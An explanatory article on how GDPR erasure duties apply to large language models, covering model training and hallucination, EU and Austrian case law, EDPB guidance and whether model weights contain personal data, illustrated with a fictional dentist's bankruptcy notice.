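# Erasure duties and AI outputs: what must a model say about a person after their data is removed?

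## What does deleting a person from an AI model involve?

The right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, allows a person to require an organisation to delete personal data about them. In the European Union, its main source is Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. The right developed around search engines. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held in *Google Spain* that a man could have Google remove a newspaper notice from the results for his name. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google processed 3,231,694 requests of this kind over the next five years.

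Deleting a person from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is harder than removing a page from a search engine. An engineer can find the page's entry in the search engine's index and delete it, but a language model has no entry for a person. The model also still produces sentences about anyone whose name a user types in, so deleting the old information does not determine what it will output next.

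### What Article 17 requires

The European Union defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", who is called the data subject. The duty to erase falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If two organisations decide this together, the data subject can ask either one to erase the data. The duty also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services, paid or free, to people inside it. Zhang and colleagues argue that organisations that train language models should count as controllers, because they use scraped pages for their own purposes rather than those of the original publishers.

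The controller must erase the data if any one of six grounds applies:

- it no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or processed them;
- the data subject withdraws the consent on which the processing rested, and no other legal basis supports it;
- the data subject objects under Article 21 and no overriding legitimate grounds exist, or the objection is to direct marketing;
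- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase them;
- the controller collected the data while offering an online service directly to a child.

For a model that learned from scraped web pages, the third and fourth grounds probably matter most. Nobody asked the people on those pages for consent. The campaign group Privacy International says in *Large language models and data protection* that the only legal basis a developer could plausibly invoke is its own "legitimate interest", and doubts that indiscriminate scraping qualifies. If scraping doesn't qualify, the processing was unlawful from the start. Even if it does, the data subject can object, and the controller must then demonstrate compelling grounds to continue.

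Five exceptions limit the right. The controller may refuse erasure to the extent that it needs to process the data for freedom of expression and information; for a legal obligation, a public-interest task or official authority; for public health; for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would probably make that work impossible or seriously impair it; or for legal claims. Each exception covers only a particular use of the data. A newspaper may have good reason to keep a page in its archive while a company that copied the page has none.

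The controller must erase the data "without undue delay". People often confuse this with the separate time limit in Article 12, which gives the controller one month to tell the data subject what it has done about the request, with up to two further months if requests are complex or numerous. A controller that refuses must give its reasons within the first month and say that the person can complain to the supervisory authority (the national data-protection regulator) or go to court. It cannot charge a fee unless it can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it may ask for proof of identity when it has reasonable doubts about who is asking. Article 19 also requires the controller to notify each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless that is impossible or disproportionately hard. A controller that made the data public must take reasonable steps to tell others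 who are processing copies about the erasure request.

Disputes over erasure often involve three related rights. Article 16 gives the data subject a right to rectification, which means having inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. Article 18 gives a right to restriction, which lets the controller keep the data but hardly use them, for example while it checks a complaint about their accuracy. Article 21 lets people object, on grounds relating to their own situation, to processing that rests on legitimate interests or a public task.

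Organisations struggle to erase personal data even from an ordinary database. The *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's supervisory authorities, surveyed 764 controllers and rated overall compliance "average". Controllers had trouble deleting data from back-ups, and some used weak anonymisation instead of deletion. Anonymisation is supposed to change data so that they no longer relate to an identifiable person. Part of the difficulty is that the GDPR never defines erasure. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* lists purging, anonymisation and delisting (removing a result from a name search while the page stays online) as forms that deletion has taken, with the legal standard depending on the case.

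The GDPR may be amended, but the existing Article 17 still applies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its own position at that point, and final negotiations cannot start until it does.

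### How a model stores facts and invents them

Developers first gather an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a stretch of text. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually followed would have received a slightly higher probability. Training repeats these two steps many times. To answer a question, the finished model calculates next-token probabilities from the user's words, selects a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

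Training on a sentence about a dentist slightly changes numbers that the model also uses for many other sentences, rather than storing a fact under the dentist's name. Models can still reproduce some passages from their training data, which researchers call memorisation. Zhang and colleagues found it easy to extract memorised personal data from models, sometimes without asking for it.

A model can also produce a fluent sentence when it lacks the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. When asked for the title of his dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title, year and university, and none had the title or year right.

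Birthdays show why. The form of a sentence about a birthday is easy to learn, but no pattern in the text reveals the date for a person whose birthday the model has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the errors of a base model, meaning one that developers have not yet tuned into an assistant:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates a false statement, and err_iiv is its error rate when sorting valid statements from random false ones in an even mixture. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible valid and false statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is normally small after this first stage of training. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If the model has no information about the date, err_iiv is near one half, and nearly everything the model generates about the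 birthday will be false. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would no longer match the text it learned from, so δ would be large.

A related bound covers facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to concepts that do not exist, cites several earlier studies which found that models fabricate more about a subject the rarer it is in the training data. Most private individuals appear in that data very rarely.

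Later training can teach a model to abstain, which means answering that it has no information or will not reply. Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage abstention because they award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score.

Two studies of models' internal workings suggest why a model may make up an answer when it lacks information. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a circuit, active by default, that leads the model to state that it has too little information. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates a "known entity" feature that switches the circuit off. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the feature can still suppress the refusal, and the model makes something up. *The Commit-Abstain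 Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a different order of events in ten small open models. The push towards answering built up in the earlier layers of the network, and the push towards abstaining came later and was often too weak to reverse it. On questions with no supportable answer, the models favoured answering 27% of the time on average, with a range from 11% to 41%.

The accounts differ on which tendency comes first, and Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. But in both, whether a model answers is partly separate from whether it has the facts. Removing what a model has learned about a person while leaving her name familiar could therefore create the same condition in which Anthropic saw a model make up answers.

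### Marta Lindqvist's bankruptcy notice

Marta Lindqvist, a fictional dentist, went bankrupt years ago. The official notice was still on a public website when an AI company scraped it for training data. The company relies on its legitimate interests as the legal basis for using the notice. Lindqvist objects, and the company can show no compelling reason to keep using it, so the third ground of Article 17 applies. Information about her may be in four places.

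The training files are the simplest place to delete from. The company finds the notice, deletes it, and deals with duplicates and back-ups. This keeps the notice out of the next model trained on those files but doesn't change the model already in service.

Any trace of the notice in that model is in the weights, which have no line of text to delete. The company could train a new model from scratch without the notice, or it could try unlearning, which alters the existing model so that it behaves as if the notice had never been in the data. According to Leiden Law Blog, it is debatable whether such approximate methods amount to complete and permanent erasure. There is also a dispute over whether weights contain personal data at all.

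Many chatbots also search the web or a private collection when a question arrives, and give the model the text they find along with the question. If the search returns the official notice, the model can repeat it even if the company has removed all trace of her from the weights. Removal here means deleting the notice from the collection or, if it is on someone else's website, keeping it out of searches for her name. In that case the page stays up, and its publisher is a separate controller that may have its own exceptions.

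Retrieval does not guarantee a true answer either. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on law, medicine, research and coding. Even with web search, about 30% of the claims from the best system tested lacked support, compared with roughly 60% without it. Models sometimes cited a suitable source and then invented details that were not in it. Newer models have appeared since, and the test did not cover facts about private individuals, but models could make the same error in a biography as easily as in an account of a court case.

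The last place is the model's answer. The company can block or filter replies about Lindqvist, which is known as output suppression. According to Leiden Law Blog, some regulators have proposed filtering and AI companies appear to have adopted it, although the underlying data remain. Copies of an answer may also persist in chat logs or wherever the user pastes them. Most of the legal trouble arises because an invented answer, unlike the bankruptcy notice, may have no original, in which case a search of the training files for the false sentence would find nothing to delete.

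Suppose the company deletes the notice from its files, alters the weights so that the model no longer reproduces it, and turns off web search. A user asks who Marta Lindqvist is. The model may:

(a) say that it has no information about her;

(b) call her a physiotherapist in another city;

(c) say that she was convicted of fraud.

Answers (b) and (c) are both fabricated substitutes, meaning false but plausible statements that take the place of the removed information. The same prediction process can produce both, although a remnant of the old notice could also contribute to (c), since bankruptcy and fraud often appear in the same texts.

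This raises three legal questions. The first is whether the company erased the old data, here the bankruptcy notice, under Article 17. None of the answers settles this alone, because even answer (a) could come from a filter in front of a model that still holds the notice.

Whether the new statement is lawful depends first on whether an invented sentence about Lindqvist is personal data. If it is, the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) applies, which requires reasonable steps to erase or correct inaccurate data. Under that principle, (b) and (c) are equally false.

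Defamation is a matter of national law, separate from the right to erasure, and mainly concerns damage to her reputation. Answer (c) accuses a dentist of a crime. Answer (b) gets her job and city wrong, which might lose her some patients but would rarely make anyone think worse of her.

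## What have courts and regulators accepted as effective erasure?

Whether the AI company has erased Marta Lindqvist's bankruptcy notice depends on what erasure means, which the GDPR does not define. Courts and regulators have given partial answers in disputes about exam scripts, search results and insurance records. None of these disputes involved a language model, but lawyers will use them as analogies when one does.

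### Destroying an exam script

In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are both personal data. Nowak was a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam. In May 2010 he asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent him some documents but withheld his exam script, which it did not regard as personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed with the institute. The dispute eventually reached the Irish Supreme Court, which referred it to the CJEU.

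The Court discussed erasure when it considered what rights a candidate would gain from that ruling. A candidate cannot use the right to rectification to improve his answers after the exam. But in paragraph 55 the Court wrote that "it cannot be ruled out" that he may, after some time, have the right to ask the institute to ensure that his script is "erased, that is to say, destroyed". By then the exam procedure has closed and nobody can challenge the result, so the institute no longer needs a script that identifies its author.

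The phrase is weak authority for a duty to wipe everything, although it reads like a definition and a data subject who wants that will certainly quote it. The Court was interpreting Directive 95/46, the 1995 law that the GDPR replaced, and it could have decided that exam scripts are personal data without mentioning destruction.

The Court's reasoning also supports a milder requirement than destruction. It relied on a rule against keeping data "in a form which permits identification" for longer than necessary. An institute could obey that rule by removing everything that identifies the candidate and keeping the answers, perhaps to study which questions people find hardest. The directive also listed "blocking, erasure or destruction of data" as orders a regulator could make, which suggests that erasure did not always mean destruction. Still, no court has overruled paragraph 55. The EDPB cited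 it in its 2026 report on erasure, in a footnote to a passage about controllers that anonymise data instead of deleting it.

### Removing a search result and leaving the page

Mario Costeja González, the complainant in *Google Spain*, got only part of what he asked for. He objected to two pages of the newspaper *La Vanguardia* that announced a property auction to recover his social security debts, a matter settled years before. According to the case summary published by InterLex, he wanted the newspaper to remove or alter the pages, and he also complained about Google. 5RB's *Google Spain SL v Agencia Espanola de Proteccion de Datos* explains that the Spanish supervisory authority rejected the complaint against the newspaper because it had published the information lawfully.

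The CJEU held that a search engine operator is itself a controller with its own duty to delist in certain circumstances, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. SCL's *Google Spain* notes that this duty can apply even if the page stays online and its publication is lawful. A name search lets any internet user put together an overview of someone from scattered pages, and the Court treated that as a separate intrusion from the original publication. The remedy covers only name searches, so Google can keep the page in its index, and a user who searches for the auction by its address may still find it.

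The French supervisory authority, CNIL, wanted Google to delist results on every version of its search engine worldwide. In *Case C-507/17* (2019), usually called *Google v CNIL*, the CJEU held that EU law does not require this, but that Google must delist on the versions for all the member states. According to the Court's press release, which Privacy Laws & Business reproduces, Google must also, if necessary, use measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people searching from a member state from reaching the links through a version outside the EU. The Court left the French court to decide whether Google's measures were good enough.

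European Law Blog's *Google v CNIL Case C-507/17* (2019) points out that, under paragraph 72 of the judgment, national authorities and courts can still order worldwide delisting after weighing privacy against freedom of information. Without such an order, the right is satisfied under EU law even if people in New York can still find results that are delisted in Paris.

Asking a chatbot "Who is Marta Lindqvist?" is much like typing her name into a search engine, except that the chatbot writes the overview itself. The delisting judgments therefore give Lindqvist a good argument that the chatbot's company has its own duties over what appears in response to her name, regardless of what the website that published the notice is allowed to do. They also suggest that a court might accept a safeguard that a determined user could get around.

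The search-engine rulings give much less support to the claim that blocking an answer erases the data behind it. The page about Costeja González stayed online because an organisation other than the search engine held it and had its own legal grounds for publishing it, whereas an AI company holds its model's weights itself. The comparison between a chatbot and a search engine works best when the chatbot finds the official notice by searching the web.

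After delisting, Google still keeps the page's entry in its index. That entry leads to a page that is lawfully online, and it serves searches unrelated to the man's name. A developer who cited this as a precedent for keeping a trace of Lindqvist's bankruptcy inside a model would have to explain what comparable use the trace has.

Delisting helps even less with statements that have no source, because it removes a link to a page that somebody wrote. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), too, the CJEU considered search results that linked to existing articles, which were allegedly false. The Austrian supervisory authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, came closer to the chatbot problem in August 2018, when a man complained that a search engine completed his name with suggested search terms. Its annual report, *Datenschutzbericht 2018*, describes whether Article 17 lets people suppress such suggestions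 as a new and legally unanswered question. The authority dismissed the complaint without answering it, because the man had sent his request through an online form and kept no copy, so the authority could not tell exactly what he had asked for.

### The insurer and "Max Mustermann"

In December 2018 the Austrian authority decided another case, DSB-D123.270/0009-DSB/2018, which dealt directly with the method of erasure. A man had asked an insurance company to delete all his data. It deleted some and anonymised the rest. He complained that deletion should take priority over anonymisation, and that someone might later identify him from the anonymised data.

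The law firm LHR's *GDPR* gives the fullest account of what the insurer did. It deleted the man's inquiry, the offer it had prepared, his email address and telephone number, and his electronic history. An employee then manually overwrote the name and address in the remaining customer record with "Max Mustermann", the German equivalent of John Doe, and a sample address. The dummy customer had the same gender and date of birth as the real one. The insurer merged the old customer entry into the new one to secure the change technically, and told the man that it would finally destroy all the data by March 2019.

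The Datenschutzbehörde dismissed his complaint, and the decision is final. It held that a controller may choose how to carry out an erasure. Removing the link between the data and the person is in principle an acceptable method, because the GDPR does not apply to data that no longer relate to a person. The authority also noted that Article 4(2) lists "erasure or destruction" among the forms of processing, and reasoned that the legislator would have had no reason to name both if they were identical.

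The authority applied a strict standard to the anonymisation. Neither the controller nor anyone else may be able to restore the link to the person without disproportionate effort. The man's worry about future re-identification did not change the result, because the authority did not require complete irreversibility. If the erasure was adequate when the controller carried it out, it would still count even though new technology might one day make reconstruction possible.

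The insurer changed the customer's name and address, deleted some of the attached facts and left the rest unchanged. Accounts differ on how many facts remained. LHR writes that the insurer kept information about earlier insurance contracts, whereas the law firm Wolf Theiss, in its *Austrian GDPR-tracker*, calls the remaining customer relationship "content free". On either account, nothing false remained under the customer's own name, so this was not a decision that false data can replace true data. A fabricated substitute about Lindqvist would keep her name and change the facts, and the Austrian authority had no reason to consider whether that could count as erasure.

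The decision also seems inconsistent with its own standard for anonymity. The Swiss site datenrecht.ch quotes the authority as writing that data are anonymous only if the controller has aggregated them until no individual events are identifiable. Aggregation means combining many people's data, as in a table of claims by age group, but the insurer had a single record with one man's real date of birth and gender. If it also held the dates and terms of his old contracts, a colleague who had handled them might easily have recognised him. The law firm DORDA's *Austria* mentions an older ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, under which blacking out a paper file is sufficient if it covers the name and all other data about the person. The insurer's treatment of its customer record looks less thorough.

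The insurer's evidence may have decided the case. It explained each step and supplied several screenshots showing that it had removed the link to the customer. According to DORDA, the authority also required the log files to be anonymised, with screenshots as proof. Logs are easy to overlook, but an entry recording that an employee had changed a particular customer's name to Max Mustermann would reveal whose data it was.

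The broader argument for anonymisation is stronger than its application in this case. According to datenrecht.ch, data-protection law applies only while data can be linked to a person, so it cannot require more than removing that link. A controller would also be free to collect the same anonymous data the next day, so forbidding it to keep them would make little sense. This seems right if the anonymisation is complete. But the decision is one national authority's application of the rule, and regulators and courts elsewhere do not have to accept the same evidence.

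### What regulators found in 2025

Seven years later, 32 supervisory authorities across Europe took part in a coordinated action to examine how controllers handle erasure. Nine opened or continued formal investigations, and the others gathered facts. They contacted 7,943 controllers, of which 764 replied, and the EDPB adopted the combined report on 10 February 2026. The report's recommendations are not binding, but the underlying GDPR duties are.

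Most replies came from public administration, health, education, finance and retail, and most of the controllers had not received an erasure request in the previous two years. The report is therefore mainly about ordinary organisations with conventional databases. If they struggle to delete a customer's data, a company with a trained model is unlikely to find it easier.

The authorities identified seven recurring problems. Controllers lacked internal procedures, trained staff poorly and told data subjects too little about their rights. They also misapplied the exceptions to erasure and had trouble deciding how long to keep data. The other two problems, anonymisation and back-ups, concern what happens to the data itself.

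Controllers often anonymise data they want to keep for statistics. Authorities in several countries found that this "anonymisation" was sometimes only partial masking, which hides part of an entry, or basic pseudonymisation, which replaces a name with a code. According to the EDPB, neither meets the GDPR's requirements for deletion. Some mid-sized controllers used strong methods, while some large ones used weak masking. When the EDPB adopted its report, it was still working on separate guidelines on anonymisation.

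Nowak shows why pseudonymisation falls short of erasure. An examiner may mark a script that carries only a candidate number, without knowing who wrote it. The CJEU held that the script is still the candidate's personal data, because the institute that set the exam can match the number to the candidate "easily and infallibly". The information that identifies someone does not all have to be held by one person. A company that replaces "Marta Lindqvist" with "customer 4471" but keeps the list of customer numbers still holds data that relate to her.

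Half of the authorities that responded were concerned about back-ups. Many controllers excluded them from erasure requests by default, without giving a reason. Others waited until a newer back-up overwrote the old one, or deleted data in stages over such long periods that one authority found it hard to judge whether this was "without undue delay". The EDPB accepts that editing a back-up may be unwise, since a controller needs an intact copy after an event such as a ransomware attack. A controller that leaves its back-ups unedited for this reason should keep a record of erasure requests and, as far as possible, reapply them to any system it restores.

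Some controllers replace the personal data in their back-ups with strings of random characters, which the EDPB lists among its best practices. This removes the information while keeping the structure of the file. It is more thorough than the Austrian insurer's replacement, since random characters can replace facts as well as names. They also would not be mistaken for information about the person, as with "x7Qp2" in an occupation field.

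Some controllers let people delete a profile or an app and thought this complied with an erasure request, but kept the account and possibly other personal data in internal systems where only the company could see them. The EDPB regards this as a confusion that undermines the right to erasure. An AI company that stops its chatbot from answering questions about Lindqvist should expect a regulator to ask what data about Lindqvist remains in its systems.

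The fines the report mentions were for simpler failures. Finland's authority fined a private parking company €75,000 for faults that included keeping personal data it no longer needed, and a court later reduced the fine to €70,000. The Dutch authority fined another company €6,000 for ignoring removal requests and having no procedure for them. One authority reported that most complaints it receives are about delays and refusals, which a regulator can often resolve without testing whether a deletion method works.

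### Four working criteria

These decisions suggest four criteria for judging an erasure: whether anyone can reverse it, whether the data still relate to the person, whether the erasure reached every copy, and whether the controller can prove it. No court or regulator has combined them into a single test.

Courts and regulators differ on how irreversible erasure must be. Taken literally, *Nowak* requires destruction. The Austrian authority required only that restoring the link take disproportionate effort, and it disregarded techniques that did not yet exist. The Austrian standard is more workable, because hardly any digital deletion is safe against every conceivable recovery. But it makes the effectiveness of an erasure depend partly on the cost of recovery. If one inexpensive program could restore a deleted record, the controller would struggle to argue that the effort was disproportionate.

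Delisting would fail this test, since Google could restore a link at any time. The delisting cases can still be right, because they concern what a search engine must do about a page that others may lawfully publish. They are of little help in deciding what a controller must do once it has lost its own right to hold the data.

Removing a name is not enough to break the link to the person. The directive applied in *Nowak* covered people who are identifiable "directly or indirectly", and required consideration of all the means that the controller or anyone else was reasonably likely to use to identify them. The GDPR takes the same approach. If the AI company edits its training files so that the notice describes the bankruptcy of "a dentist", but leaves in the town, the date and the address of the surgery, anyone who lives there could probably name her. Deleting those details as well would bring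 the notice much closer to anonymity but make it less useful.

Controllers' most common difficulty seems to be keeping track of copies. The EDPB found that some could not locate all the data covered by a request, and one believed that emails were exempt from erasure by default. Controllers also need to account for log files, as the Austrian insurer's case shows, and for copies held by others, because the GDPR's notification duties extend beyond the controller's own systems. The EDPB cites *Proximus* (2022), in which the CJEU applied those duties in the case of a telephone subscriber who wanted to be removed from a directory.

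Deleting more data than a person asked for may also violate their right to erasure. On the same day as its Max Mustermann decision, the Austrian authority found that a credit agency had violated a man's right to erasure by deleting all of his data when he had asked it to delete only part. He also wanted the agency to correct or restore his data, but it had no record left to correct. The decision carries limited weight because it applied Austria's earlier data-protection law and was under appeal when the authority reported it.

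The controller largely bears the burden of proof and must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR. The EDPB recommends that controllers verify each erasure and be able to show that it took place, and it praises software that automatically records deletions. The Austrian insurer won with screenshots and a clear explanation of its procedure. For the training files in Lindqvist's case, the AI company could produce similar evidence: a search that finds the bankruptcy notice, a record of its deletion, and a second search that finds nothing. It could not take the same screenshots of the weights, because they contain no searchable text.

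## Does the duty to erase reach the trained model?

The AI company must remove information about Marta Lindqvist from its model's weights only if the weights hold personal data about her. If they don't, Article 17 doesn't cover them, and her rights extend only to the training files, any documents the chatbot retrieves, and its answers. The CJEU has never ruled on whether a language model's weights hold personal data, and regulators have disagreed.

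### Hamburg's argument from tokens

The best-known argument that weights hold no personal data is in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI). A typical model receives the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") as eight tokens, including "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller" and "ogen". The last of these is also part of "personenbezogen", the word German law uses for "personal" in "personal data". The model does not contain the name itself, only numbers that make "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would give "Mühe" ("effort"). In the authority's view, these numbers reflect patterns in the language and contain no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

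The authority compared this with things the CJEU has accepted as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or something that person owns, which a fragment like "ller" does not do. The authority concluded that the stored numbers do not "relate" to anyone, so it makes no difference how easily somebody could identify a person. Denmark's authority reached a similar conclusion in 2023, likening a model to a statistical report, which contains only aggregated findings.

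The token argument is weaker than it looks, because parts that carry no information about a person individually can carry it when arranged together. No single letter in a printed bankruptcy notice carries information about Lindqvist, and the same letters occur in countless other words, but the notice as a whole does carry information about her. For a model, the question is whether the weights together make a true sentence about her more likely than it would otherwise be. The Müller example explains how a model learns to spell a common surname, but a link between one woman's full name and her bankruptcy is a different kind of pattern.

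HmbBfDI knew that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but it doubted that this was conclusive, for two reasons. First, a model can produce a correct statement about someone by coincidence. Second, under CJEU case law, a means of identification counts only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. One research team had reported an attack that cost about $200, but the authority objected that this figure covered only the queries, not the team's expertise and time or the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text. Getting around a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

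These objections have some force when the attacker is an outsider, but much less when the question is what the developer can do, because the developer has the training files and can query its own model as often as it likes.

Under the Hamburg thesis, storing a model would not count as processing personal data, and unlawful training would not make later use of the model unlawful. The paper gives the example of a person who types their name into a company's chatbot and receives false information. They can ask the company for access, rectification and, where the conditions are met, erasure, but only for the input and the output. According to a footnote, the accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself.

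The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) took a middle position that same month. It argued that a model contains personal data only if they appeared often enough in training for the model to memorise them. The model holds these data in pseudonymised form, and the prompt is the key to them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application. On this view, a model trained on one copy of Lindqvist's notice would probably hold nothing about her, whereas one trained on fifty copies might hold some of her data.

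### The EDPB's two-part test

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters (its weights) as mathematical objects. These objects can differ from the original text and still retain its information about someone.

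A model is anonymous only if two things are both insignificantly likely, taking account of all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use:

- someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- someone obtains such data by querying it, whether or not they meant to.

Direct extraction means getting personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of the chat window. A filter on the chatbot's answers can make it less likely that someone will obtain personal data through the chat, but may do nothing to make direct extraction less likely. The test also applies to every data subject, so a model whose weights reveal one person's medical history is not anonymous, even if everyone else's data is well protected.

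According to the EDPB, some models can never pass, including any model designed to answer questions about a specific person with personal data from its training. The two-part test is for models designed for other purposes, which is how the developer of a general chatbot would describe its product.

The company has to supply the evidence. An authority should look at how the company chose and filtered its sources, and whether it tested the model against known attacks. One such attack, membership inference, tries to work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the model is anonymous, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The lack of anything like the Austrian insurer's screenshots would therefore count against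 the company, not Lindqvist.

The test is unclear about false answers. The EDPB accepts that people may obtain "accurate or inaccurate" personal data from a model, because the model infers it statistically. In one passage it advises authorities to check that outputs do not "relate to the data subjects whose personal data was used to train the ...". On a literal reading, a model that wrongly calls Lindqvist a physiotherapist fails, because her notice was in the training files and the answer is about her. But the summary of the test, a few paragraphs later, refers only to obtaining "such personal data", so a company could argue that the EDPB meant data that came from the training files.

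Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) has since moved away from its thesis. The legal scholar Pesch (2025) cites two independent sources who reported that the authority expressly abandoned it at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training. The court's minutes record that the authority made a statement, but not what it was. In its annual report for 2025, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), the authority puts it more mildly, writing that the EDPB's opinion replaces the "impulse" of the Hamburg theses. It does not call the theses wrong, and it still concentrates its supervision on safeguards in the system around the model.

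Opinion outside the regulators is divided. Germany's federal authority received 30 usable submissions in a consultation in summer 2025, more than half of them from business. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026) reports that two thirds wanted to judge each model by its risk. One sixth thought that models are always anonymous, a view the EDPB had already rejected, and one sixth thought that they never are. To honour requests for access, correction or erasure, 76% favoured measures in the system around the model, and only 4% considered unlearning usable. The respondents were organisations that chose to take part, and many of them have an interest in avoiding changes to their models.

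### What a regulator can order

Suppose the company trained on Lindqvist's notice without a legal basis, and its model is not anonymous. The EDPB confirms that she can request deletion under Article 17, and that an authority can order deletion even if she doesn't ask. The authority can also fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both.

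Any such order must be proportionate. The authority may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the infringement, the amount of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the company could fix the problem another way, such as by retraining. A regulator seems unlikely to order the destruction of a model with millions of users because of one dentist's bankruptcy notice. But Article 17 contains no exception for erasure that is technically difficult, so Lindqvist could have a right to erasure from the weights even if the regulator orders something less.

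The opinion also considers companies that use a model somebody else trained unlawfully. They should check where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. Under Article 19, the developer may have to notify them of an erasure. In its annual report, HmbBfDI complains that a company can hardly prove that a large language model was developed lawfully, because the training data usually come from the open web and nobody can document them fully.

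Developers have a strong incentive to argue that their models are anonymous. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect its later use. The company must do more than assert that the model is anonymous, and the regulator can still act against the training.

All this is guidance to supervisory authorities. They should take "utmost account" of it, but a court could interpret the GDPR differently.

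### Personal data for whom?

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks in the EU, had collected comments from people affected by the resolution of Spain's Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and only the Board could match the codes to the people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the Board had not told people that Deloitte might receive their data.

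The Court held that coded comments are not automatically personal data for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify who wrote them. But the Board had to inform people when it collected their comments, and at that point it could identify them. It therefore had to mention Deloitte as a recipient, whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters. The case fell under the data-protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

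Under the judgment, whether a language model's weights are personal data can depend on who holds them. A developer has the training files, so it can check whether an output matches a real record. A hospital that downloads the model and lets staff use it only to shorten X-ray reports might have no realistic way to get personal data out of it. The EDPB's opinion had already allowed authorities to treat an internal model differently from one open to the public.

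This relative approach may not help an AI company much in Lindqvist's case. Deloitte needed the Board's list to connect a comment with its author, but a chatbot user who types in Lindqvist's name already knows whom the answer is about. If the true facts are in the weights, anyone who can ask the question can probably identify the person they concern.

Releasing the weights does not help the company either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July for public consultation, apply *SRB* to data that change hands. If an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the data are personal for both. A developer that publishes its weights must therefore consider what the people who download them can do. Where data are anonymous only for the recipient, the original controller keeps all its duties.

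In *SRB*, the Court did not decide whether erasure should be judged from the developer's perspective, though one could read the judgment as support for that approach, since the developer owes the duty. The draft guidelines expressly leave aside the interpretation of erasure provisions.

### Comparing a model with and without the person

The draft guidelines give three criteria for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link the data to information about the same person elsewhere, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about someone. Data that meet all three are anonymous, while those that fail one need further analysis and may still be anonymous.

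Inference is the most important criterion for language models. The EDPB treats AI models as data that represent correlations in the original information, and notes that users can get new information about a particular individual by prompting a model. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and it must rely on the data being tested, not on general knowledge or facts about the general population.

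The guidelines illustrate the difference with an example about colour. Someone might infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but it doesn't make the original statement personal data, because nothing in that statement came from him.

A footnote describes how to test whether an inference about a person relies on that person's data. Let D be the original dataset and D′ the same dataset without any data on John Smith. Let A be the process that produces the supposedly anonymous result, and S some property of John Smith. The tester tries to infer S from A(D) and then from A(D′). If the inference works equally well from both, it cannot depend on John Smith's data, because D′ contains none. If it works only from A(D), it depends on his data.

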